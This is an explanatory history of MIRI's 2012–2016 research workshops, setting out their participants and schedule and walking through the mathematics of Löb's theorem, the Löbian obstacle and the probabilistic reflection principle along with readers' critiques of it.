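# MIRI's research workshops, 2012 to 2016: the mathematics they produced and the mathematicians they reached

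## What the workshops were and the mathematics they started from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Between November 2012 and December 2016 it held 23 research workshops. Groups of four to twenty people met for one day to three weeks to work on problems in logic, probability, decision theory and, in 2016, machine learning. Most of the problems concerned an idealised reasoner, or agent, that has to reason about its own beliefs, about other agents that are reasoning about it, or about a more capable successor it could build.

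The best-known results are a theory that can describe its own probabilities almost exactly and a family of programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each can prove that the other will. Several participants later devised logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It is hard to say how much of this the workshops caused, or whether they drew in mathematicians from outside MIRI's circle.

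### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For its first four years it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2006, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its effort went into outreach, such as the annual Singularity Summit conference and Yudkowsky's long series of online essays, The Sequences. Over twelve years, its published research on making AI safe consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers.

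In early 2013, after a winter of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI decided to cut back on outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that can keep improving itself without losing humane values. It later called this programme agent foundations. By April, when it gave its reasons in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI 2013), it had also taken its new name, passed the Summit to Singularity University and spun off its training in rational thinking as a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

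MIRI argued against doing more outreach partly because others could do it better. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about the same risks, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI still valued strategic research, on how AI might develop and what could be done about it, but thought that very few people could do it well and that newcomers found it hard to catch up. A mathematical problem seemed easier to hand over. Any mathematician with the right background could understand it quickly, and might work on it without sharing MIRI's views about AI. In April 2013 the evidence for this was thin. MIRI pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on a draft of a recent result within hours of its appearing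 online, but a comment takes only a few minutes to write, and MIRI hoped mathematicians would do much more.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, had further reasons. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting in October 2013, records him as expecting certain strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems. He also thought that technical work attracted more able people than strategy did, and he wanted them to think about strategy too. In the same meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could map out the theory and find the money to pay them. MIRI used workshops to gather these people. It kept to this course, and *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley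 computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### Why workshops, and what for

The idea came from an experiment that had gone better than expected. In November 2012 four people spent a week together in Berkeley and came away with the core of a paper on probability and truth. MIRI reckoned that further workshops, with four to eight participants, would cost only about $5,000 each. It had little money for hiring, and in any case it did not yet know what sort of researcher, or what sort of working arrangement, would produce the mathematics it wanted. A series of short meetings with varied casts was a cheap way to find out. (The meetings soon outgrew the plan. The July 2013 workshop had eight participants, but the three after it had between eleven and thirteen.)

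MIRI set three goals for the workshops and for the written descriptions of open problems that went with them:

- to identify researchers whom MIRI should hire to work full-time on the theory;
- to expose more researchers to the problems;
- to make concrete progress on the problems.

A single meeting could not easily do all three jobs, because newcomers need teaching and the people best able to teach them would otherwise be proving theorems. From 2014, MIRI partly separated the jobs by holding some workshops for veterans and others for beginners.

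There was a forerunner. In March 2010 the institute had held a workshop on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Yudkowsky attended, along with Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher, Anna Salamon and about a dozen others who came for some of the discussions. Its lasting product was a private mailing list. MIRI credits the list with much of the subsequent progress on its preferred family of decision theories, mostly through people who did not work for MIRI. The ideas travelled slowly, however. *Timeline of decision theory* records that Drescher posted a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor" to the list in April 2010, and that Vladimir Slepnev published it only in May 2011. Dai's proposal UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory, went to the list in 2011 and reached a public blog post in September 2013. (An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have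 looked best before it saw its evidence.)

Results from earlier workshops had also taken a long time to appear, even as drafts, according to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a post on the discussion site Less Wrong. In December 2013 the participants therefore set aside time to write during the meeting and in the days just after it, and produced seven short write-ups.

### How a workshop ran

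MIRI invited the first participants directly. For the second workshop, in April 2013, it named the original four and eight more people in advance. From June 2013 it also had an open application form, which it encouraged anyone with a strong mathematics background to fill in, even if they could not attend the next workshop. Later, MIRI could also find people to invite through MIRIx, the local study groups it supported.

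Through May 2014, a workshop usually lasted about a week. Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on its problems, and a few visitors came only for the first day. Participants spent the rest of the time working in groups on open problems. From 2015 on, no workshop lasted longer than three days.

The table is based on the participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops*, and its head counts include MIRI's own staff. MIRI gives totals and institutions but no names for the four meetings of May and June 2016, which were part of a larger Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI. In the table, "logical uncertainty" means uncertainty about statements, such as unproved conjectures, whose truth is fixed by logic but not yet worked out.

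| Dates | Place | Days | People | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 Nov 2012 | Berkeley | 8 | 4 | Self-reference and probabilistic logic |
| 3–24 Apr 2013 | Berkeley | 22 | 12 | Several open problems at once |
| 8–14 Jul 2013 | Berkeley | 7 | 8 | Self-trust; logical uncertainty |
| 7–13 Sep 2013 | Berkeley | 7 | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 Nov 2013 | Oxford | 7 | 11 | Reflective agents; logical uncertainty |
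| 14–20 Dec 2013 | Berkeley | 7 | 13 | Self-trust; logic and probability |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | 9 | Various problems, veterans only |
| 4–6 May 2015 | Berkeley | 3 | 9 | Decision theory (introductory) |
| 29–31 May 2015 | Berkeley | 3 | 11 | Logical uncertainty (introductory) |
| 12–14 Jun 2015 | Berkeley | 3 | 11 | Decision theory (introductory) |
| 26–28 Jun 2015 | Berkeley | 3 | 11 | Reasoning about smarter successors (introductory) |
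| 7–9 Aug 2015 | Berkeley | 3 | 11 | Logical uncertainty (introductory) |
| 28–30 Aug 2015 | Berkeley | 3 | 11 | Decision theory (introductory) |
| 1–3 Apr 2016 | Berkeley | 3 | 8 | Self-reference in type theory and proof software |
| 28–29 May 2016 | Berkeley | 2 | 20 | Transparency of AI systems |
| 4–5 Jun 2016 | Berkeley | 2 | 14 | Robustness and tolerance of error |
| 11–12 Jun 2016 | Berkeley | 2 | 20 | Specifying preferences |
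| 17 Jun 2016 | Berkeley | 1 | 20 | Agent models and multi-agent dilemmas |
| 12–14 Aug 2016 | Berkeley | 3 | 9 | Decision theory, veterans only |
| 26–28 Aug 2016 | Berkeley | 3 | 11 | Machine learning and AI safety |
| 21–23 Oct 2016 | Berkeley | 3 | 8 | Machine learning and AI safety |
| 11–13 Nov 2016 | Berkeley | 3 | 13 | Agent foundations, mostly veterans |
| 1–3 Dec 2016 | Berkeley | 3 | 10 | Machine learning and AI safety |

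### A theory that can describe its own proofs

The early workshops drew on a small body of mathematical logic from the 1930s to the 1950s. It begins with formal theories, each of which consists of a precise language, a set of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose language covers the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. "PA proves φ" means that there is a proof of the sentence φ from PA's axioms.

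PA is a theory about numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to make it deal with proofs as well, by giving every sentence a code number. One scheme assigns a number to each symbol, uses those numbers as the exponents of successive primes, and multiplies the results. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2, the sentence 0=0 gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone who factorises 90 can recover the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can be coded in the same way. This coding lets PA describe itself, although whole numbers seem unlikely candidates for self-description, as the course notes *Gödel's Proof* remark.

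A computer can test whether the number n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m, so PA can express this relation between the two numbers and settle each particular case. Putting "there is some n such that" in front gives a formula for "the sentence with code m is provable in PA". Logicians abbreviate this with a box, so □φ is the sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when PA proves φ.

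The box obeys three rules, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* traces to David Hilbert, Paul Bernays and Martin Löb.

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because any proof of φ has a code, and PA can verify that this code encodes a proof of φ. The second holds because joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can formalize that construction. The third comes from carrying out the argument for the first inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

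The list does not include □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ"), which a newcomer would expect to find there. Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every φ, but that doesn't mean PA can prove it. Most of the difficulties in the early workshops come from this gap between what someone who trusts PA believes and what PA can prove.

The last tool is the diagonal lemma. For any property F that PA can express, there is a sentence S for which PA proves "S if and only if the code of S has property F". To construct S, let d(n) be the code of the sentence you get by putting the number n into the formula with code n. The formula "d(x) has property F" has some code, k. Putting k into it gives the sentence S, "d(k) has property F". By the definition of d, d(k) is the code of S. Programmers use much the same trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

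### Gödel and Tarski

Applying the lemma to the property of being unprovable gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, then by rule 1 it would prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case G is true, because G is true exactly when it has no proof.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out that argument within PA. Write ⊥ for a plain contradiction such as "0 does not equal 0". The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that PA is consistent. PA proves each of these lines:

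1. G → (□G → ⊥), from the equivalence that defines G.
2. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 1, using the first rule once and the second rule twice.
3. □G → □□G, by the third rule.
4. □G → □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.

The contrapositive of line 4 is ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which means that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove G. If PA could also prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, no consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

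Adding the consistency of PA as a new axiom gives a theory that proves PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Repeating this with each new theory gives a sequence in which every theory can prove the consistency of the earlier ones but not its own.

Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth, from 1936, has an even shorter proof. Suppose PA had a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ, it proved "True(code of φ) if and only if φ". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which PA proves "L if and only if not True(code of L)", a formal version of the liar paradox. Together, the two equivalences imply that L is true if and only if it is not true, so PA is inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore has no such formula. Provability avoids the paradox because a sentence can be true without being provable, as G is.

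### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Such a sentence is true exactly when it is provable, but it is not obvious whether it is provable. Löb answered in 1955 by proving more generally that, for any sentence A, if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable.

The proof resembles a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". If S is true, then what it says holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have just proved S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. This argument can't be carried out in arithmetic because, by Tarski's theorem, arithmetic has no formula for "is true". Löb's proof uses "is provable" instead. Assume that PA proves □A → A. Then PA proves every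 line below.

1. S ↔ (□S → A), for a sentence S that the diagonal lemma supplies.
2. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 1 by the first two rules, as in the proof about G.
3. □S → □□S, by the third rule.
4. □S → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □A → A, the assumption.
6. □S → A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. S, because line 1 makes S equivalent to line 6.
8. □S, from line 7 by the first rule.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

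Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is the contradiction ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent.

By the theorem, proving □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A") in PA is enough to prove A, and the cooperating programs of April 2013 depend on this. The theorem also limits self-trust, because PA proves □A → A only for those sentences A that it proves anyway.

### Why an agent would meet these theorems

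Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, from Peano arithmetic (PA) and some axioms about its surroundings, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that is faster and knows more but follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot foresee all the successor's actions, so it cannot check them one at a time. It has to argue more generally that whatever the successor does will be safe, because the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe.

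The difficulty lies in the "therefore", which requires □(this action is safe) → (this action is safe) for actions that the first agent has not examined. By Löb's theorem, the agent's theory proves this implication for an action only if it already proves that the action is safe. If the theory proved the implication for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent needs the same inference when deciding whether to rely on its own future conclusions or whether to rewrite part of its own code, so the obstacle arises even without a separate successor.

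The tower of theories partly solves this problem, because an agent with a stronger theory can approve a successor with a weaker one. But that successor can approve only one with a still weaker theory, so an agent meant to improve itself many times would lose some reasoning power at each step.

Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who attended several of the workshops and later joined MIRI's staff, wrote an expository paper (introduced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015) explaining why MIRI's papers kept citing Löb's theorem. He says the theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it is reasoning about. It is most relevant where engineers want formal verification, or where researchers want clean proofs about simplified problems.

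That is a fairly modest claim, but not everyone accepted that the subject was important. In the meeting whose transcript Open Philanthropy published, Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had taken part in the April 2013 workshop, disputed that reflection was a well-acknowledged problem in AI. Muehlhauser conceded that the easiest route to general AI was probably a patchwork of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which would look nothing like an agent that waits for proofs. But he replied that a system designed for safety from the start would have a different architecture.

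There was also a purely mathematical reason to hope that the limits set by the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb could be avoided. Those theorems concern sentences that are true or false and proofs that exist or do not, but it might be enough for an agent to be very nearly sure of its own reasoning. The four people who met in Berkeley in November 2012 set out to replace truth with probability.

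## November 2012: four people and a theory that can describe its own probabilities

Paul Christiano, of the University of California, Berkeley, came to the first workshop already thinking that a language might contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, even though Tarski's theorem shows that it cannot define truth for them. He also thought he could prove that consistent probabilities of this kind exist by using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a certain sort of function sends at least one point to itself. He worked on this for a week with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and with Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google.

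In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the Less Wrong post announcing the result, Yudkowsky wrote that the four spent most of the week proving that one version or another of the idea could not work, or would be no use to an AI that rewrites itself. A version that looked as if it might work came a day after the workshop was supposed to end. A commenter remembered this as the last official day, when only Christiano and Herreshoff still had the energy to come into the office. Yudkowsky replied that everyone had happened to be in town for an extra day, that he had stayed away, and that he thought Bárász had come in.

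The idea and the method of proof were Christiano's, so the week's work probably contributed the exact form of the principle. That is partly a guess, since the announcement does not describe the failed versions. But the surviving version differs from several impossible ones only in details such as whether an inequality is strict, and spending a week refuting similar versions is a good way to find such details. Christiano might have found them alone, more slowly. Yudkowsky wrote that without the hope that a rational agent must somehow be able to reflect on itself, the week would have produced "just another batch of impossibility results". That is hard to test, though philosophers with no interest in building AI were looking for positive results on the same problem at about the same time.

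MIRI put a draft of the paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, online on 22 March 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The draft's introduction describes two older responses to that theorem. One is to discuss each language only in a richer one, and the other is to let some sentences, such as the liar, be neither true nor false. The four disliked the second because it leaves undefined many sentences about self-reference that are not paradoxical, and because the language cannot express that a sentence is undefined. Using probabilities seemed a smaller sacrifice, since people are already unsure of most of what they assert.

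### Probabilities for sentences

Take a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), in a language L. Let P assign to every sentence φ of L a number P(φ) from 0 to 1, which we can think of as an ideal reasoner's degree of belief in φ. Some assignments make no sense, such as one that gives 0.9 to both φ and its negation. The draft calls P coherent if it could have come from uncertainty about which of many possible worlds is the real one. The worlds are models, structures in which every sentence of L is either true or false. More precisely, P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the models so that, for every φ, P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true.

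An equivalent definition does without models. P is coherent exactly when it obeys three rules:

1. P(φ) = 1 whenever logic alone proves φ.
2. P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent.
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Weights on models clearly obey these rules. To show the converse, that any P obeying the rules comes from weights on models, the draft builds a theory at random. It goes through all the sentences in order. When the earlier choices leave a sentence open, it adds the sentence with the probability P assigns it given those choices, and adds the negation with the remaining probability. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model, and the probability that it contains φ is P(φ).

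If this reasoner is certain of T's axioms, it is also certain of every theorem of T, however long the proof. It can assign intermediate probabilities only to sentences that T neither proves nor refutes.

### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

Adding a new symbol Pr to the language gives a larger language, L′, in which the reasoner can think about its own beliefs. The expression Pr('φ'), where 'φ' is the code number of φ, is meant to stand for the number P(φ). P must now assign probabilities to the sentences of L′ too, including those that mention Pr. Coherence doesn't ensure that Pr matches P. A coherent P can assign probability 1 to both φ and the false sentence Pr('φ') = 0.

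The obvious remedy is to require that the reasoner know its own probabilities exactly. If P(φ) is below 0.3, the reasoner must be certain that it is below 0.3; if P(φ) is 0.3 or more, the reasoner must be certain of that; and the same goes for every other number. No coherent P can satisfy this. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence W for which T proves

W ↔ Pr('W') < 0.3.

In words, W is "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3". If P(W) is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain that Pr('W') < 0.3, which is equivalent to W, so P(W) = 1, a contradiction. If P(W) is 0.3 or more, the reasoner is certain that W is false, so P(W) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

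### The weaker principle

The version that survived the workshop asks for slightly less. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

When P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does, however narrow the interval. The only case the principle doesn't cover is when P(φ) equals an endpoint.

W now has exactly one consistent probability, 0.3, whereas the liar sentence has no consistent truth value. If P(W) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, and hence certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that W was false, so P(W) would be 0. Neither argument applies when P(W) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to P(W) being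 just under 0.3, which is what W amounts to, and 0.7 to P(W) being 0.3 or just over.

Pr('W') can have a 30% probability of being below 0.3, yet be certain to be above 0.29, above 0.299, and so on forever, only if it falls short of 0.3 by an infinitesimal in models with a total weight of 0.3. An infinitesimal here is a positive quantity smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. The result therefore needs "nonstandard" models, which satisfy all the axioms but contain extra numbers. Logicians have long known that theories like PA have such models.

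### Why such an assignment exists

So far we have dealt with one awkward sentence, but L′ contains infinitely many, and a value that satisfies the principle for one might violate it for another. The draft uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem to show that a single P can satisfy the principle for all of them at once. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to the draft, sets out the argument.

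Let A be the set of all coherent assignments on L′ that give probability 1 to T. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all Q in A that give probability 1 to the sentence a < Pr('φ') < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. Each Q in f(P) describes P correctly, though it may describe itself incorrectly. If some P belongs to its own f(P), it describes itself correctly, as the principle requires. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a P exists if six conditions hold.

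1. A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model; interpret Pr in any way you like and put all the weight on that model.
2. A is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member. Averaging the weights on the models gives this.
3. A is compact, which here means that every sequence in A has a subsequence converging to a member of A. The space of all assignments of numbers from 0 to 1 is compact by a theorem of Tychonoff. A is a closed part of it, because each rule of coherence is an equation about at most three sentences, and such equations survive limits.
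4. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T, let Pr('φ') stand for the actual number P(φ), and put all the weight there.
5. f(P) is convex. If two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.
6. f has a closed graph. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). Then Q must be in f(P). To check this, suppose a < P(φ) < b. From some point on, a < Pₙ(φ) < b as well, so Qₙ gives the report a < Pr('φ') < b probability 1, and so does the limit Q.

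The strict inequalities matter in the sixth condition. If the principle used a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, the values Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above, always outside the interval, and the argument would fail. When a reader suggested closed intervals, Yudkowsky replied that the group had tried them without luck. They don't work because they would bring back the exact self-knowledge that W rules out.

### What the theorem does not give

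The proof shows that a suitable P exists, but no program could compute it. P puts every theorem of PA above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes below 1/2, and a commenter on the announcement pointed out that no program that always gives an answer can do both. Another reader asked whether this line of work might one day give a probability for P = NP, a famous question about the limits of efficient computation. This P can't help with that, because if the axioms settle the question, P already gives it 0 or 1, and the only way to find out which is to find the proof.

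The principle itself also has a problem. Stuart Armstrong, of the 2010 decision theory workshop, found a sentence G that is equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. P(G) must therefore be 1, which means the reasoner is wrongly certain that its probability for G is less than 1. Christiano answered that the probabilities P assigns to statements about itself can be wrong by an infinitesimal, and that nobody should expect P to be reliable on exact statements.

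Armstrong then asked whether the system could prove its own reflection principle, which would make it refute G while giving G probability 1. It can't. Suppose the general principle, written out with Pr, and the rules of coherence were all true in some model. The argument we just used would then work inside that model and give Pr('G') = 1, making G false there. But P(G) = 1, so the models in which G is false have total probability 0. The reasoner therefore gives probability 1 to each correct interval report about itself, but probability 0 to the general principle that it always does so.

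The draft ends by describing Tarski's theorem as, in a sense, "an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires. That seems fair for W, because an infinitesimal error is enough to escape the paradox. It seems too generous for general statements, because although the reasoner's errors about individual numbers are infinitesimal, it is as wrong as possible about the principle as a whole. The draft leaves open whether there is a weaker but still interesting principle that is true of P and to which P assigns probability 1.

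This matters for the Löbian obstacle because an agent needs a general reason to trust conclusions it has not yet seen before it can approve a successor, and this reasoner rejects the general statement. MIRI did not claim to have removed the obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that doing so would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### Readers check the draft

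Less Wrong readers went through the draft line by line, and the authors had posted a revised version by 26 March. A commenter called tickli found the most alarming problem. As printed, the main theorem guaranteed reflection only for sentences of L, the original language, which cannot mention Pr. That version is trivial, because one can choose a model of T and give each sentence of L probability 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. No paradox can arise, since none of these sentences is about probabilities. Benja Fallenstein, who had written about the Löbian obstacle, worked out that the statement was merely missing a prime. It should have said L′, which the proof did cover. With the prime restored, an assignment of only 0s and 1s fails, since W must get 0.3.

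The same commenter objected that the draft had not shown P to be definable in L. The prime does not resolve this objection, because the theorem only constrains how a new symbol added to the language behaves. That is a weaker result than the word "definability" in the title might suggest.

Fallenstein found another gap, this one in how the draft handled induction. PA's principle of induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property the language can express. The draft fixed T before adding Pr, so those axioms did not cover properties that mention Pr, and the reasoner could not use induction on facts about its own beliefs. Fallenstein proposed a condition on T under which the proof would still work with Pr allowed in the axioms. Christiano first thought he meant something more ambitious, then agreed that the proposal looked as if it would work.

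The draft's definition of coherence also had a mistake. It left out the rule that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities and instead had a rule that contradictions get probability 0, which the mathematical physicist John Baez thought unnecessary. Readers of the *Walkthrough* then tried to derive from the draft's rules that "A and B" must have the same probability as "B and A", but could not, because the rules do not imply it. You can use one set of weights on the models for sentences whose leftmost part is A and another set for all other sentences, and the draft's rules still hold. Once you add the rule about equivalent sentences, the rule about contradictions is unnecessary, as Baez thought. A contradiction q is equivalent both to "q and q" and to "q and not q", so P(q) = P(q) + P(q), which is possible only if P(q) = 0.

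Abram Demski, who had published his own method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, worried that the reflection principle ran in only one direction. If P(φ) is in an interval, the reasoner is certain of it, but what follows from the reasoner's being certain? Perhaps P could satisfy the principle cheaply by giving probability 1 to every statement about itself. One of the authors replied that coherence forbids this, since a coherent P cannot be certain both that Pr('φ') is above a and that it is below a. The principle also has a converse of a kind:

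if P(a ≤ Pr('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that P(φ) were above b. Then the reasoner would be certain that Pr('φ') is above b, and would give probability 0 to its lying in the closed interval from a to b. The case below a is similar. So if the reasoner gives any positive probability to its own value lying in a closed interval, the value does lie there. The author accepted the mismatch between < and ≤, comparing it to the way programmers avoid testing decimal numbers for exact equality. Demski found this sufficient, but another reader still wanted to know that nothing better was possible. G at least rules out the two-way version with open intervals. The reasoner is certain that Pr('G') is below 1, so that version would require P(G) to be below 1, but P(G) is 1.

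Gary Drescher argued that an agent could make the wrong choice even if its probability assignment P was coherent and satisfied the reflection principle. Let D be a sentence equivalent to Pr('D') < 0.1, so that P(D) = 0.1. The agent can choose option A, which pays 10 if D is false and nothing if D is true, or option B, which always pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, so the agent ought to take it. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B, and considers D more likely than not conditional on choosing A. It then values option A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it expected.

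The reflection principle cannot rule this out, because it fixes Pr only up to an infinitesimal. If the probability of choosing A is 0, then Pr('the agent chooses A') is zero or infinitesimal, and so is Pr('D, and the agent chooses A'). When both are infinitesimal, the conditional probability of D is their ratio, which can be almost anything.

Fallenstein had met similar problems and doubted that a stronger principle would easily solve them. If the reflection principle also had to hold on the supposition that the agent takes A, the agent would have to imagine taking A when A is not its best choice, and an agent of this kind never takes an option that isn't its best. He suggested computing the value of each option directly, without supposing that the agent has chosen it. Fixed points would then correspond to the Nash equilibria of classical game theory, in which no player gains by changing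 strategy alone. This would bring back defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he did not want. He later used a similar idea to model agents that reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. Drescher noted that nobody had claimed the reflection principle was enough for making decisions, and his example shows that it isn't.

### Mathematicians and philosophers

Baez gave the draft its most visible attention. He posted about it on Google+, where 26 people shared the post, and then wrote a longer blog article. The only evidence of Timothy Gowers's response is the quick comment that MIRI mentioned and a remark under Yudkowsky's announcement that Gowers and Baez seemed to be taking an interest. Neither shows what Gowers thought of the result.

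In October 2013 Christiano spoke about the theory in Harvard's logic series. *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, MIRI's introduction to the video of the talk, credits him with the idea and says it was developed further at a series of workshops.

Demski had started on the problem before the workshop, in an August 2009 mailing-list post called *self-referential probability theory*. At first he thought the liar paradox would rule out any theory of this kind, but another member of the list pointed out that nothing justified the step in his argument from "X" to "X has probability 1". The obvious version of the paradox therefore fails, and Demski hoped that a system with self-referential probabilities could learn its way up Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The workshop draft added an existence proof for a precise principle.

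Philosophers also reached the problem independently, as Catrin Campbell-Moore's account of the literature shows. Hannes Leitgeb proposed a theory of self-referential probability in 2012. In 2013 Michael Caie used a sentence like W, with 1/2 in place of 0.3, to argue that rational beliefs need not obey the laws of probability, because those laws conflict with a person's knowledge of their own beliefs. The workshop draft can serve as a reply to Caie, because it keeps the laws and weakens the self-knowledge.

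Campbell-Moore replied differently in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (*The Review of Symbolic Logic*, 2015). She argued that we cannot simply ban such sentences. Suppose a politician called Smith says he puts little trust in whatever the country's next Prime Minister says today, and then becomes Prime Minister himself. He has unintentionally made a claim about his own belief in that very claim. In Campbell-Moore's theory, some sentences get only a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. She also restated the principle of self-knowledge using a truth predicate, so that if it is true that φ has probability at least α, then that fact has probability 1. The "if" part need not hold for a sentence like W, so the contradiction disappears. However, such a sentence may get no definite probability, whereas the workshop's theory gives W a probability of exactly 0.3.

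Her short paragraph on the workshop draft, then still unpublished, contains the most serious technical criticism. The draft's P badly fails the Gaifman condition, which logicians often impose on probabilities for arithmetic. Under this condition, the probability that some whole number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. But there is a property for which the draft's P gives probability 1 to some number having it, and probability 0, for every n, to any of the numbers up to n having it.

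A sentence K from the comments on the draft shows how this happens. K is equivalent to Pr('K') = 0. If P(K) were positive, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and so certain that K was false, which would make P(K) zero. So P(K) = 0, and the reasoner is certain that K is false, which means it is certain that Pr('K') is not 0. It is then certain that Pr('K') is greater than 1/n for some whole number n. But for any particular n, such as a million, it is also certain that Pr('K') is less than 1/n. This is like being certain that a machine will stop one day, but also certain, for each particular day, that it won't stop on that day. Campbell-Moore's theory can satisfy a suitable version of the condition.

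### Later work on the principle

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 post that grew out of a local MIRIx workshop in Seattle, took up the opposite of W, a sentence H that is equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is above 1/2". Löb's theorem had settled the corresponding question for Henkin's sentence, and the author hoped to analyse H by proving a probabilistic version of the theorem. The reflection principle does not determine P(H). If P(H) is above 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that, so P(H) must be 1; if it is below 1/2, P(H) must be 0. Both values are consistent, so two reasoners with the same axioms can assign H probabilities of 0 and 1 without either breaking the principle.

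*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even a little exact self-knowledge can cause a contradiction. It starts from a deliberately minimal set of axioms for probabilities that can apply to sentences about probability, then adds the axiom that if φ has probability 1, "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. The proof that this system is inconsistent uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then by the new axiom "λ has probability 1" would too. That sentence is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1. So λ does not have probability 1, which means that λ is true. But this argument proves λ, and anything provable in the system has probability 1, so λ has probability 1 after all, which is a contradiction. As with G, the contradiction arises partly from making the principle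 an axiom that the reasoner must be certain of. The proof does not exclude a model of the original axioms in which the principle holds for every φ.

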